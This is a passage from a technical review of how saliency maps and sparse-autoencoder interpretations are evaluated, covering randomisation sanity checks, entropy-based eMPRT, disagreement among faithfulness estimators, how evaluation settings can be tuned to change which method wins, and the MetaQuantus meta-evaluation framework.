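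Random attribution always did worse under eMPRT than under the original test, which rates it as nearly perfect. This is an improvement, but in some settings LRP with the ε rule, GradCAM and SmoothGrad scored slightly below random attribution. Two maps of uniform noise have about the same entropy, so random attribution should score about 0. A method that ranks below it must therefore have produced maps that became no more complex, or even simpler, when the network was fully randomised.

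### Whether a random network needs a more complex map

That could be a fault in those methods or in the test. A classifier outputs a distribution over classes, whereas a saliency map scores pixels. A network that assigns similar probabilities to a thousand classes may still respond mainly to a few pixels, and a confident one may use texture from the entire photograph.

Linear classifiers make this clear because their gradient maps are their weights, which measure sensitivity exactly. The table shows three pairs of these maps, with each map's scores grouped into four equal bins between its lowest and highest scores.

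| Map before randomisation | Map after randomisation | Spearman correlation | eMPRT score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 50, 100 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 | 1 | 0.88 |
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 50, 100 | 1 | −0.47 |
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 | 8, 7, 6, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 | −1 | 0 |

In the first row, the score is high although both maps rank the pixels in the same order. In the second row, the same two maps are swapped and the score is negative, although the method did nothing wrong. In the third, the ranking is reversed and the score is zero, because a histogram doesn't record which pixel has which score. Real random weights would rarely produce such neat pairs, but the examples show that eMPRT doesn't measure whether the map changed. The original argument for rejecting a method was that its maps stayed the same after the network had lost its learning, and an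 eMPRT score, low or high, can't establish whether they did.

This may happen with GradCAM in practice. If a random network gives mostly negative values for the requested class, the final ReLU can leave the map blank, with all its pixels in one bin. The map's entropy is then 0, so the score is −1, the lowest possible, even though the map has changed as much as it could.

The test is more reasonable for tasks like recognising a single object against a background, where a trained network should have learned to ignore much of the picture. Even there, Hedström and colleagues mention object size as one factor that may affect the scores. If a bird fills the frame, an accurate map of the trained network is already spread out and has less room to become more complex.

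This limit on the rise also affects comparisons between methods. With 100 bins, the entropy can't exceed $\ln 100$, or about 4.6. A method whose original maps have an entropy of 1 can therefore score up to 3.6, while one that starts at 4 can score at most 0.15. Hedström and colleagues regard dividing by the original complexity as an advantage because it makes scores more comparable, but it also favours methods whose maps start out sparse.

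Guided backpropagation probably benefits from this, because random convolutional layers let through the background that trained ones remove, as Nie and colleagues found. Full randomisation would then turn a sparse drawing of the object into something like the whole photograph, a large rise in complexity that does come from the weights. But the map may still be nearly the same for every class, and eMPRT doesn't measure that. The new ranking therefore doesn't overturn the finding that guided backpropagation largely ignores the layers that decide between classes. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of explanation methods, still lists guided backpropagation as failing the randomisation test.

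Hedström and colleagues also conclude that all ten methods do poorly in absolute terms, because no method's maps reached the entropy of random attribution even after full randomisation. This standard seems too strict, since only uniform noise fills all the bins evenly. For a map of 224 by 224 pixels, independent Gaussian noise has an entropy of only about 3.9 with 100 bins, because most of its values lie near the middle of the range. On MNIST, integrated gradients with a black baseline assigns zero to every black pixel. This puts nearly 80 per cent of the pixels in one bin, so the entropy can't exceed about 1.4, whatever the network.

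### What the number of bins does

The number of bins can change the score a great deal. With one bin, every map has an entropy of zero, and the score is undefined. With so many bins that every pixel gets its own, all maps of the same size have the same entropy, and the score is zero. The test can only register a difference somewhere in between. For the pair of maps in the first row of the table above, the scores are:

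| Number of bins | Entropy before | Entropy after | eMPRT score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.377 | 0.693 | 0.84 |
| 4 | 0.736 | 1.386 | 0.88 |
| 8 | 0.736 | 2.079 | 1.83 |
| 100 | 2.079 | 2.079 | 0 |

A map of only eight pixels exaggerates the problem. With 100 bins, an ImageNet map has about 500 pixels per bin, so its histogram is much more stable. An MNIST map has only 784 pixels, or about eight per bin. Hedström and colleagues tried standard statistical rules for choosing the number of bins but got inconsistent results. They chose 100 because it worked robustly across their tasks and methods, and they accept that other tasks may need a different number.

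The score also depends on where the bins begin and end. Hedström and colleagues count it as an advantage that the histogram normalises the maps implicitly. It does so if the bins run from the lowest score in a map to the highest, but then a single pixel can set the scale, which was the objection to min-max normalisation. Suppose a map has 10,000 pixels with scores spread evenly between −1 and 1. With 100 bins, its entropy is 4.6. If one pixel has a score of 19 instead, the bins become ten times as wide, all the other pixels fall into ten of them, and the entropy drops to 2.3. The eMPRT score would be 1 if only the trained network's map had this outlier, and −0.5 if only the random network's map had it.

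Other researchers have used different definitions of complexity. *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025), which compares explanation methods for satellite and aerial images, keeps the histogram entropy. *REPEAT* instead takes the entropy of the values themselves, treating each pixel's share of the total as a probability. The two definitions give opposite results for a map that assigns every pixel the same positive score. Its histogram entropy is zero because all the pixels fall into one bin, but its entropy under *REPEAT*'s definition is the highest possible because all the pixels have equal shares.

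## Randomisation checks in current use and on other kinds of explanation

Several recent papers on new attribution methods still run the cascade from 2018 and treat low similarity as a success. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* introduces HiT, an image classifier that produces its own maps. An ordinary vision transformer cuts an image into patches and mixes information between them at every layer, which makes it hard to trace a prediction back to a single patch. HiT blocks most of this mixing. The vector that it finally classifies is a sum of contributions, one vector $v_p$ for each patch $p$, and the map multiplies each contribution by the output layer's weights $w$ for the class:

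$$e_p = w \cdot v_p$$

These scores add up to the class score.

To check the maps, the paper randomises the network from the output layer down and measures similarity with absolute rank correlation and absolute Pearson correlation. It sets no pass mark in advance. The correlations end up below 0.5, which the paper treats as a large change, and it concludes that the highlighted regions are what the model sees. That conclusion doesn't follow, because maps of pure noise would have had even lower correlations. The paper's account of the check cites only Adebayo and colleagues and doesn't address any of the later criticisms.

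HiT was almost certain to pass the randomisation check anyway, because under its formula new weights $w$ must change the scores. Some similarity between the original and randomised maps may remain, because with random weights the typical size of $w \cdot v_p$ is proportional to the length of $v_p$, so patches with long vectors tend to get large scores whatever the weights. HiT's scores add up to the class score by construction, which is better evidence for its maps. This evidence is still incomplete, because attention sets each patch's share by comparing all the patches, so changing one patch also changes the contributions of the others.

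*One Wave To Explain Them All* computes gradients for wavelet coefficients instead of pixels. Each coefficient measures how strongly a pattern of a certain size, such as a coarse edge or a fine texture, occurs at a certain place. The paper's main comparison relies on inserting and deleting features, and the cascade is a supplementary check.

The choice of similarity measure matters here because converting pixel gradients to orthonormal wavelet gradients preserves the angle between any two signed maps but can change how the scores within each map rank. Suppose a two-pixel image has the gradient (2, 1) in the trained network and (1, 2) in the random one. The simplest wavelet transform takes the sum and the difference of the two values and divides each by $\sqrt{2}$, which gives (2.12, 0.71) and (2.12, −0.71). The cosine similarity is 0.8 before and after the transform, but the rank correlation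 goes from −1 to 1. A tester who compares the rank correlations of wavelet maps and pixel maps may therefore be measuring only the change of coordinates.

### Object detectors

An object detector's output needs more explanation than a classifier's because it includes a class and four box coordinates for each object. Padmanabhan and colleagues made separate maps for these outputs. They applied the same four explanation methods as in their test with random labels to Faster R-CNN, SSD and the newer EfficientDet-D0. They randomised the weights from the last layers backwards and used SSIM to compare the class maps. They used only 15 images because the maps took so long to compute.

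They also judged the maps of the fully randomised detectors by eye on six criteria. A method gained a point if, for example, the texture of the map or the range of its scores had changed. It lost a point if the map looked like the output of an edge detector or contained artefacts such as a checkerboard pattern. A method that met at least one criterion got a bonus point and counted as passing. All four methods scored 7, the maximum, on EfficientDet-D0 and 5 on SSD. On Faster R-CNN, integrated gradients scored 5 and guided backpropagation scored 1, with or without SmoothGrad.

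Every combination passed under this rule because the range of the scores changed every time. The rule is very easy to pass, since rescaling a map is enough to change its range. Padmanabhan and colleagues nevertheless describe Faster R-CNN as failing, and in their conclusions they call SSD's explanations insensitive to the weights.

The clearest example of failure is Faster R-CNN, whose guided backpropagation maps contained a checkerboard pattern that persisted as the weights were randomised. The pattern kept SSIM high even when it shifted across the image. Someone using the method to debug this detector would see a grid that probably comes from the architecture and reveals little about what the detector learned.

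Padmanabhan and colleagues conclude that the quality of an explanation depends more on the detector than on the explanation method. Their results for guided backpropagation support this only weakly. As they note, EfficientDet-D0 has no ReLUs, so guided backpropagation is the same as the plain gradient on that detector. The gap between 7 and 1 is therefore between two methods as well as two detectors. For integrated gradients, which works the same way on both detectors, the gap is only between 7 and 5.

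### Sparse autoencoders on random language models

Random networks can also help to test explanations that are not saliency maps. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and at each layer it represents every token by a long vector of numbers, called activations. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that learns to rewrite each vector $x$ as a combination of a few directions from a large dictionary:

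$$x \approx \sum_j z_j d_j + b$$

The encoder computes the strengths $z_j$, most of which are zero for any one token. The decoder supplies the directions $d_j$ and a constant $b$. Each strength and its direction together are called a latent, which researchers hope stands for a concept the language model uses, such as legal terminology.

Nobody has the correct list of concepts, so researchers rely on quality scores here too. For an auto-interpretability score, a language model reads passages in which a latent is active and writes a short description. A language model then uses this description to predict where the latent is active in other passages, and more accurate predictions give a higher score.

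Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, computed such scores for Pythia, a family of language models, using sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared the trained models with three random versions:

- the model's original random weights, from before any training;
- weights redrawn from a Gaussian distribution with the same mean and variance as each trained weight matrix;
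- the same redrawn weights, but with the trained token embeddings, the vectors that represent the tokens at the start.

Heap and colleagues trained a new SAE for each version of the language model and scored 100 latents from each. MPRT compares the explanations themselves, whereas this test compares their quality scores, and the latents being explained may be completely different. Similar scores are therefore evidence against relying on the metric, but they don't show that the SAE is unaffected by the language model's weights.

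On the largest model, the auto-interpretability scores of the trained and random versions overlapped. Measures of how accurately the SAE reconstructed the activations were often similar too. The gap was wider for small models, and Heap and colleagues note that an earlier experiment with one-layer transformers had found a clear difference. When they trained SAEs with a very small dictionary and only four active latents per token, auto-interpretability stayed about the same, although reconstruction became clearly worse.

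Their control kept the trained weights but replaced each token's embedding with fresh random noise at every occurrence. Its auto-interpretability scores were close to chance, much worse than those of random networks with a consistent vector for each token. This suggests that the score depends heavily on whether a token always has the same embedding. The comparison doesn't show that training is irrelevant, because a trained network can't carry out its usual computation on noise.

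The trained models did differ from the random ones in the range of tokens that activated each latent. Heap and colleagues measured this range by entropy, which eMPRT applies to the scores in a map. A latent's entropy is 0 if all of its activation in its most strongly activating passages falls on one token, and it rises as the activation spreads over more tokens. Entropy tended to be lower in the random models, and it did not rise from layer to layer as it did in the trained ones. For example, one latent in a late layer of a random network responded to "Stark" in Starkville, in the company name Stark Raving Solutions and in Tony Stark. A latent in the trained model responded to "Development" and "Authority" in passages about economic development.

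High entropy alone does not indicate quality, since the noise control also had consistently high entropy. Heap and colleagues found that only the trained model had latents that responded to many different tokens and still matched their descriptions well. In the random models, latents that responded to more tokens were usually harder to describe. They regard entropy as a preliminary, indirect measure of how abstract a latent is.

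### Why a random model can have interpretable latents

Heap and colleagues explain with a simple model how a random network can preserve structure in its input. Suppose that an input vector is a combination of a few feature directions, $x = Dz$, where the columns of $D$ are the directions and most entries of $z$ are zero. Multiplying by a random matrix $W$ gives

$$Wx = (WD)z$$

The directions have changed, but the same few entries of $z$ are active. For example, a random matrix with rows (2, 1) and (−1, 1) maps the vectors of three words, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, −1), to (2, −1), (1, 1) and (−3, 0). Each word still has its own direction, so an SAE can learn a latent for it, and the latent is easy to describe because it responds to that word.

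Real networks also contain non-linear steps, which may add structure. After Heap and colleagues passed word vectors and matching Gaussian noise through a random two-layer network, an SAE could describe both with fewer active latents than before at the same accuracy. They leave open whether preserved or added structure matters more in a random transformer.

Random convolutional networks similarly preserve the edges of a photograph in their gradient maps. If a saliency map shows the same edges before and after randomisation, that can be a reason to reject the method for debugging. An SAE trained on a random language model, however, may describe that model's activations quite accurately, because the model does give different tokens different activations. Its good score is therefore not evidence against the SAE, but it does mean that an equally good score for a trained model is not evidence of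 learned computation.

Whether preserved structure looks meaningful depends on the data. Heap and colleagues cite earlier work on chess in which SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained transformers than from random ones. They suggest that single words often already correspond to concepts, while a useful chess concept such as a knight fork need not appear sparsely in the input. They tested one family of language models, mostly on one text collection, and don't claim that SAEs fail to find learned features in trained models.

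### Autoencoders with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model trained and instead randomised part of the sparse autoencoder (SAE). In the first baseline, they fixed the decoder's directions at random values and trained the rest of the SAE. In the second, they let training move the decoder's directions but kept each one's cosine similarity to its random starting point at 0.8 or more. In the third, they fixed the encoder's directions at random values, so training could change only the decoder and how strong a match had to be to activate a latent.

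The table shows averages over three runs for one type of SAE on a middle layer of the language model Gemma-2-2B. Explained variance is the share of the variation in the activations that the SAE reproduces. Sparse probing tests how well a single latent predicts a concept such as a text's sentiment, where a score of 0.5 is chance. Causal editing tests whether changing latents can alter one fact about a subject, such as the country Paris is in, without affecting other facts.

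| SAE | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Decoder kept near random start | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Decoder fixed | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Encoder fixed | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

Korznikov and colleagues overstate their results when they report that their baselines match fully trained SAEs. Their abstract takes the best baseline for each measure, but no single baseline comes close on all of them. Across three layers from two language models, the fully trained SAE was significantly better in all 30 comparisons on explained variance, 21 of 30 on probing and 20 of 30 on editing. A probing score of about 0.7 is still weak evidence for the learned directions, since random ones score almost as well.

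The baseline that did best on editing is also less random than it sounds. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point $r$ can be written as

$$d = 0.8\,r + 0.6\,u$$

where $u$ is any unit vector perpendicular to $r$, and training is free to choose it. If $u$ points along a real feature of the language model, $d$ has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with that feature. Two random directions in this model's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of only about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that such a decoder has practically no chance of reaching 0.8 with a given feature, but an SAE may not need that much to be useful.

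The auto-interpretability results have a similar problem. The baseline that kept its decoder near the random start scored 0.88, against 0.90 for the fully trained SAE. But this score depends only on when a latent is active, which the encoder determines, and this baseline's encoder was trained without that constraint. When the encoder's directions were fixed, only about 30 per cent of the latents scored above 0.7. Auto-interpretability scores therefore did fall when learning was restricted in the part of the SAE they measure.

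Korznikov and colleagues found more direct evidence against relying on reconstruction by testing SAEs on artificial activations built from 3,200 known directions. When some directions occurred much more often than others, all four types of SAE they tried reached an explained variance of about 0.71. But three of them recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the directions, almost all among the most frequent, and the fourth recovered 43 per cent.

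For new SAE designs, Korznikov and colleagues recommend training all three baselines on the same data with the same settings, repeating the runs where possible and reporting the gap for each measure separately. A tester should also calculate the score a useless SAE would get. The editing score averages success at changing the target fact and at preserving the others, so an edit that did nothing would get about 0.5. On a layer of Llama-3-8B, another language model, one baseline had an explained variance of zero and its probing accuracy was at chance, but it scored 0.485 for editing. The fully trained SAE scored 0.527. Both scores are close to 0.5, so the small gap mostly means that neither SAE could edit much.

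## Whether quality estimators agree with one another

Quality estimators that measure the same property should roughly agree about which explanation is better. A tester can apply them to the same explanations and compare the results without knowing the correct explanation. Estimators of faithfulness often disagree, and a small example shows that they can do so even when nobody has made a mistake.

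### Two measures of faithfulness

In pixel-flipping, the tester replaces the pixel with the highest score in the map, for instance with black, then the next highest, and so on, and records the class score after each step. If the map is faithful, the class score should fall quickly. Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, average the drop over $L$ steps:

$$\frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{k=1}^{L}\big(f_c(x) - f_c(x^{(k)})\big)$$

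Here $x^{(k)}$ is the image after $k$ replacements, and a high value is good. Other researchers report the area under the curve of class scores, where a low value is good.

Pixel-flipping uses only the order of the scores in a map. Faithfulness correlation also uses their size. The tester picks many random sets $S$ of pixels, all with the same number of pixels, and replaces each set in a fresh copy of the image, $x_S$. The estimator is the correlation, over these sets, between the total score that the map gives to the set and the drop in the class score:

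$$\mathrm{corr}_S\Big(\sum_{i \in S}\hat{e}_i,\ \ f_c(x) - f_c(x_S)\Big)$$

Suppose an image has four white pixels, each with a value of 1, and a linear classifier gives them the weights 10, 3, 2 and 1. The class score is 16, and turning a pixel black lowers it by exactly that pixel's weight. Two methods explain the prediction:

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
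| Actual drop | 10 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Map A | 10 | 9 | 8 | 1 |
| Map B | 10 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Map A has the pixels in the right order, so pixel-flipping lowers the class score from 16 to 6, 3, 1 and 0. The average drop is $(10 + 13 + 15 + 16)/5 = 10.8$. With map B, the class score falls to 6, 5, 3 and 0, and the average drop is 10, so map A scores better on pixel-flipping.

For faithfulness correlation with sets of two pixels, there are six possible sets:

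| Pixels replaced | Drop | Total in map A | Total in map B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 and 2 | 13 | 19 | 11 |
| 1 and 3 | 12 | 18 | 12 |
| 1 and 4 | 11 | 11 | 13 |
| 2 and 3 | 5 | 17 | 3 |
| 2 and 4 | 4 | 10 | 4 |
| 3 and 4 | 3 | 9 | 5 |

The correlation with the drop is 0.64 for map A and 0.92 for map B, so this estimator ranks map B higher. Map A ranks the pixels correctly but greatly overstates the importance of pixels 2 and 3. Map B correctly gives pixel 1 far more weight than the rest but reverses the order of the other three. The accurate map, (10, 3, 2, 1), would get the best possible result from both estimators, but they rank the two inaccurate maps in opposite order, and in practice researchers almost always have to compare inaccurate maps.

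### Reliability and validity

A bathroom scale is reliable if it shows the same number whenever the same person steps on it, and valid if that number is the person's weight. A scale that always shows five kilos too much is reliable but not valid. If it shows 61, 70 and 78 kilos for the same person within a minute, it is unreliable, and no single reading can be trusted. Validity also depends on what the number is meant to measure, since even a perfect scale is not a valid measure of fitness.

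*Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (2024) defines reliability and validity this way and treats reliability as necessary for validity. Testing validity directly would require correct maps. Reliability is easier to test, and Tomsett and colleagues did so using statistics from psychology, where several raters may assess a person on a series of tests. In their analogy, the network is the person, the explanation methods are the tests and each image is a rater.

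They trained a network on CIFAR-10 and computed maps for all 10,000 test images using absolute gradients, input × gradient, Deep Taylor Decomposition and DeepSHAP, which averages DeepLIFT maps over several reference images. An edge detector served as a control. They evaluated the maps with pixel-flipping, with a reversed version that replaces the lowest-scoring pixels first (so a small drop is good), and with faithfulness correlation for one pixel at a time. They replaced pixels with either the dataset's average colour or a random colour.

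Input × gradient did best in pixel-flipping when pixels were replaced with the average colour, and DeepSHAP did best when they were replaced with random colours. The reversed version inverted the ranking, with the edge detector and Deep Taylor Decomposition at the top. Tomsett and colleagues explain that both give low scores to large plain areas, which the average colour barely changes. The edge detector's low scores for these areas may well be correct, but they would be the same for any network.

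To test whether images agree on the ranking of methods, they used Krippendorff's α:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Here $D_o$ is the disagreement between the images' rankings and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance. The result is 1 if every image gives the same ranking and about 0 if the rankings are random. Psychologists often regard values below 0.65 as unreliable. The highest value in the experiment was 0.48, for pixel-flipping with the edge detector included, and faithfulness correlation never exceeded 0.18.

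These low values aren't clear evidence against the estimators. Raters in psychology assess the same person, whereas each image has its own maps, and a method may really be better on some images than on others. For example, input × gradient can't highlight a black ball, so a valid estimator should rank it lower on an image of one. A high α wouldn't establish validity either, because an estimator that ranked the methods alphabetically would get an α of 1. The low values do show that a method's average score poorly predicts which map is best for a particular image, even though the averages over 10,000 images were very precise.

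Tomsett and colleagues also correlated the estimators with each other over the images, separately for each of the four methods and the edge detector:

| Pair of estimators | Lowest correlation | Highest correlation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Faithfulness correlation and pixel-flipping | 0.00 | 0.34 |
| Faithfulness correlation and reversed pixel-flipping | −0.22 | −0.09 |
| Pixel-flipping and reversed pixel-flipping | 0.11 | 0.77 |
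| Pixel-flipping with random and with average colour | 0.57 | 0.77 |

The paper concludes that the estimators don't measure the same thing. The first row supports this. The next two rows have to be read differently because a low value is good in reversed pixel-flipping. By the paper's definitions, the negative correlations in the second row therefore show weak agreement, and the positive ones in the third row mean that images with better results in one version tended to have worse results in the other. This is probably because the network's output drops easily on some images, whichever pixels the tester replaces. Correlations over images partly measure this fragility, so they are weaker evidence of whether two estimators would choose the same explanation method.

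Tomsett and colleagues tested only one network on one dataset, and they present their results as an illustration that estimators can be unreliable.

### More methods and more estimators

Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain*, extended the analysis to 14 methods and eight datasets. Most estimators again correlated only weakly with each other. Versions of the same estimator with different replacement colours correlated at between 0.54 and 0.92 on ImageNet, and Gevaert and colleagues call them largely redundant. Tomsett and colleagues had found correlations at the lower end of this range but emphasised that the colour changed the ranking of methods. The two findings are compatible, because two closely matched methods can swap ranks even if the scores correlate at 0.8.

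Some of the disagreement between estimators seems to come from how finely explanation methods divide an image. On photographs, GradCAM and KernelSHAP did well on some estimators, while DeepLIFT, DeepSHAP and expected gradients (integrated gradients averaged over many baselines) did well on others. Gevaert and colleagues suggest that this may be because GradCAM and KernelSHAP mark whole regions, while the other three score individual pixels.

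Random sampling is another source of disagreement, because an estimator that draws random sets of pixels can give a different result on each run. Gevaert and colleagues ran one such estimator 100 times on the same 256 images because of this variation. Tomsett and colleagues had considered repeated measurements irrelevant, since the network and the explanation methods give the same output every time. For large photographs, replacing random segments gave a much clearer signal than replacing random pixels.

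One recommendation for choosing estimators is to run a pilot study on a few images and keep the estimators that have a high α and low correlations with one another. This avoids measuring the same thing twice, but it doesn't test whether an estimator measures faithfulness, because one that measured only how coarse a map is could easily meet both conditions.

*Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (Klein, Lüth and colleagues, 2024) introduces LATEC, the largest benchmark comparison. It combines 17 explanation methods with 20 estimators (11 for faithfulness, six for robustness and three for complexity) on images, 3D medical scans and point clouds. The table shows how four methods ranked on images, from 1 (best) to 17 (worst). Occlusion covers one part of the image at a time and records the drop in the class score. LRP attention combines relevance scores with the attention weights of a transformer.

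| Method | Rank in pixel-flipping | Rank in faithfulness correlation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LRP attention | 1 | 16 |
| Occlusion | 16 | 2 |
| Expected gradients | 4 | 4 |
| KernelSHAP | 15 | 13 |

Both estimators replaced 224 pixels at a time with black, so different settings can't explain the reversal in the first two rows. But 224 pixels are only about 0.4 per cent of a typical image in the benchmark. Replacing so few pixels, scattered at random, may hardly affect the prediction, in which case faithfulness correlation would measure little but noise.

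Klein and colleagues also tested whether estimators of the same property agree about a method more than random rankings would. For occlusion, input × gradient, DeepLIFT and ScoreCAM (a relative of GradCAM), the agreement was significant in only about 27 per cent of cases. With so few estimators, the test can easily miss moderate agreement, so the other 73 per cent may not have been random.

The estimators agreed much more often about KernelSHAP, which most faithfulness estimators placed near the bottom for images. The benchmark gave KernelSHAP only ten samples to score a grid of roughly 200 patches, far too few for a good estimate, so its maps probably were poor. The estimators may therefore be more useful for detecting a badly flawed map than for choosing between two decent ones.

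### How an evaluator can change the winner

The tester has to choose the replacement colour, the number of pixels to replace at a time and whether to normalise the maps. The replacement colour can decide which map counts as correct. For the earlier linear classifier with weights (4, 3, −2, −1) and the image (0, 1, 0.5, 1), replacing pixels with black gives drops of (0, 3, −1, −1). These values are the input × gradient map, so that map's faithfulness correlation is 1. Replacing pixels with medium grey gives drops of (−2, 1.5, 0, −0.5), and the same map gets 0.64. Integrated gradients with a grey baseline gets 1 with grey replacement and 0.64 with black.

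Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström (2024), in *From Flexibility to Manipulation*, deliberately searched for evaluation settings that change which explanation method scores best. They compared LRP, gradient maps and KernelSHAP using pixel-flipping, measured by the area under the curve, where lower is better. On MNIST, gradient maps scored best when uniform noise replaced the pixels, with 20.23 against 25.19 for LRP. When the pixels were blurred instead, LRP scored best, with 19.31 against 22.96 for gradient maps. Both replacements are common in published work.

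They then tried to make each method win by combining three patch sizes, three replacements and maps with or without normalisation. On PneumoniaMNIST, a set of small chest X-rays, this worked for every method:

| Settings chosen to favour | LRP | Gradient | KernelSHAP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (original settings) | 21.31 | 23.28 | 22.06 |
| LRP | 43.53 | 47.42 | 45.30 |
| Gradient | 25.86 | 19.61 | 19.99 |
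| KernelSHAP | 26.42 | 19.95 | 19.55 |

The other datasets were harder to manipulate. Across all four, three of the eight attempts to replace the original winner succeeded. Gradient maps stayed first on ImageNet throughout, though once by less than half a point.

Wickstrøm and colleagues also report large improvements from tuning the settings for one method, but many of these may only reflect a change of scale. On MNIST, the settings meant to favour KernelSHAP roughly halved all three scores and left their order unchanged. Doubling the patch size would have this effect, because the area would then cover half as many steps. Normalisation shouldn't matter here if it only shifts and rescales a map, since pixel-flipping depends on the order of the pixels, but it would matter if it also dropped the signs.

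As a remedy, they propose ranking the methods under every plausible setting and averaging the ranks. With $M$ methods and a set $A$ of settings, the Mean Resilience Rank of a method is

$$\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{a \in A}\frac{R_a}{M}$$

where $R_a$ runs from 0 for the lowest score to $M-1$ for the highest, so a low value is good here. Over all datasets, LRP got 0.29, KernelSHAP 0.31 and gradient maps 0.41. Gradient maps therefore came last, although they had won on three of the four datasets under the original settings.

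An average rank is harder to manipulate than a single score, but someone still has to decide which settings are plausible. Adding two more kinds of blurring, for example, would give blurring more weight. Wickstrøm and colleagues acknowledge that a badly chosen set of settings could make manipulation easier. They add that the approach requires a lot of computation and that the ranks depend on which methods are compared. The average also gives a bad setting, such as black replacements for images with a black background, as much weight as a sensible one.

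*On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations* (2024) compared eight attribution methods on six network architectures and four datasets. The rankings of the methods differed between settings but stayed very consistent across checkpoints from the same training run. A ranking can therefore be quite reliable for one network and one set of choices, which makes it easy to mistake for a general result.

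### Names, code and evaluation cards

Researchers also have many estimators to choose from. Dembinsky and colleagues found that earlier reviews each listed between 10 and 90 metrics. Gipiškis and Kurasova (2026), in *Evaluation Cards for XAI Metrics*, examined eleven surveys and found that some papers use the same name for different calculations, while others use different names for the same property. An example of the second problem is sensitivity-n, one of the estimators that Gevaert and colleagues tested, which correlates the total score of random sets of pixels with the drop in output, just as faithfulness correlation does. Gipiškis and Kurasova also found that some metrics have no published code.

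According to Stefanowski, there is still no scientific consensus on, or standard procedure for, evaluating explanations. He cites a review of 381 papers on explainable AI in which only 5 per cent explicitly focused on evaluating the methods in more depth.

Gipiškis and Kurasova propose that every new metric should come with an evaluation card, a one-page form modelled on the model cards that describe machine-learning models. On it, the authors would state:

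- which property the metric should measure, and whether it involves people or only computation;
- the kind of model and data it suits, and the assumptions behind it;
- where to find the code, what evidence supports the metric, how a bad explanation could get a good score and when the metric is known to fail;
- how it relates to other metrics, and which one to prefer if they conflict.

The card would make it harder to choose settings without giving a reason, but it has no field for the formula or for whether a high score is good. These omissions matter because the completed example, for a version of pixel-flipping called deletion AUC, presents a high score as an achievement, whereas Gevaert and colleagues treat a low area under the same curve as good. According to the example, deletion AUC may disagree with faithfulness correlation if the model responds non-linearly when features are removed.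 This is true, but maps A and B produced the same disagreement with a linear classifier.

### From agreement to correctness

It is tempting to trust a result more when several estimators support it. How much more depends on whether they could all be wrong for the same reason. Suppose each estimator's score is the sum of the true quality of the map, an error that all the estimators share and some independent noise. If these parts are unrelated and have variances $\sigma_q^2$, $\sigma_b^2$ and $\sigma_n^2$, the correlation between two estimators is

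$$\frac{\sigma_q^2 + \sigma_b^2}{\sigma_q^2 + \sigma_b^2 + \sigma_n^2}$$

True quality and shared error enter this formula in the same way. If true quality has a variance of 0, shared error 9 and each estimator's independent error 1, two estimators correlate at 0.9 even though neither measures quality.

The three complexity estimators in LATEC may share an error. They agreed almost perfectly and rated GradCAM and attention maps as particularly complex, although Klein and colleagues thought these maps looked more focused and less noisy than others. All three treat every pixel separately, so they can't tell a compact region from the same number of scattered pixels. Whether this is an error depends on what "complex" should mean, and the estimators' agreement doesn't help to decide that.

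Faithfulness estimators can also share an error. If pixel-flipping and faithfulness correlation both replace pixels with black, they will fail to detect that a network relies on the blank space beside a handwritten 3, because those pixels are already black.

Agreement can also come from a technical fault. For the 3D medical scans in LATEC, faithfulness correlation and two other estimators produced the same ranking of all 17 methods. For 12 of the methods, the ranks also rise in the order the paper's table lists them. This would be a strange coincidence if the ranks reflected measured differences between the methods, and it may mean that the scores were tied or missing and the software sorted the methods by position. If so, the same fault is included three times in the average rank.

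Disagreement is just as hard to interpret, because one estimator may be faulty or both may be correctly measuring different things. For a developer who only wants to know which part of an X-ray to inspect first, the order of the pixels matters most, so pixel-flipping is more relevant than faithfulness correlation. A doctor who wants to know how much each region contributed needs scores of the right size, which faithfulness correlation measures more directly. To find out whether either estimator works, a tester needs a case where they know beforehand how its score should behave.

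## How MetaQuantus tests a quality estimator

Hedström and colleagues built MetaQuantus, a framework with accompanying software, to test quality estimators when nobody knows the correct explanation. In what they call meta-evaluation, they change the image or the network in a way that should have a predictable effect on an estimator's score, then check whether the score behaves as predicted.

### The Challenge of Unverifiability

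An estimator takes a map as input, so any uncertainty about the map carries over to the score. If an estimator gives a map a score of 0.7, the tester can't tell whether that is right without already knowing how good the map is. Hedström and colleagues call this the Challenge of Unverifiability.

The MetaQuantus paper concludes that a tester without correct maps cannot establish an estimator's validity, but can still study its reliability. In the notation $\Psi(\Phi, x, f, \hat{y}) = \hat{q}$, the image $x$ and the network $f$ belong to what the paper calls verifiable spaces, where labels are available. The explanations and their scores belong to unverifiable spaces. The tester keeps the explanation method $\Phi$, the estimator $\Psi$ and all their settings fixed, changes only $x$ or $f$, and records the effect on the score.

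Earlier tests changed the estimator's own settings, such as the replacement colour, but it is hard to say how much the score should change as a result. If testers change the image or the network instead, they can at least see whether the network's prediction changed, which gives them some measure of how strong the change was.

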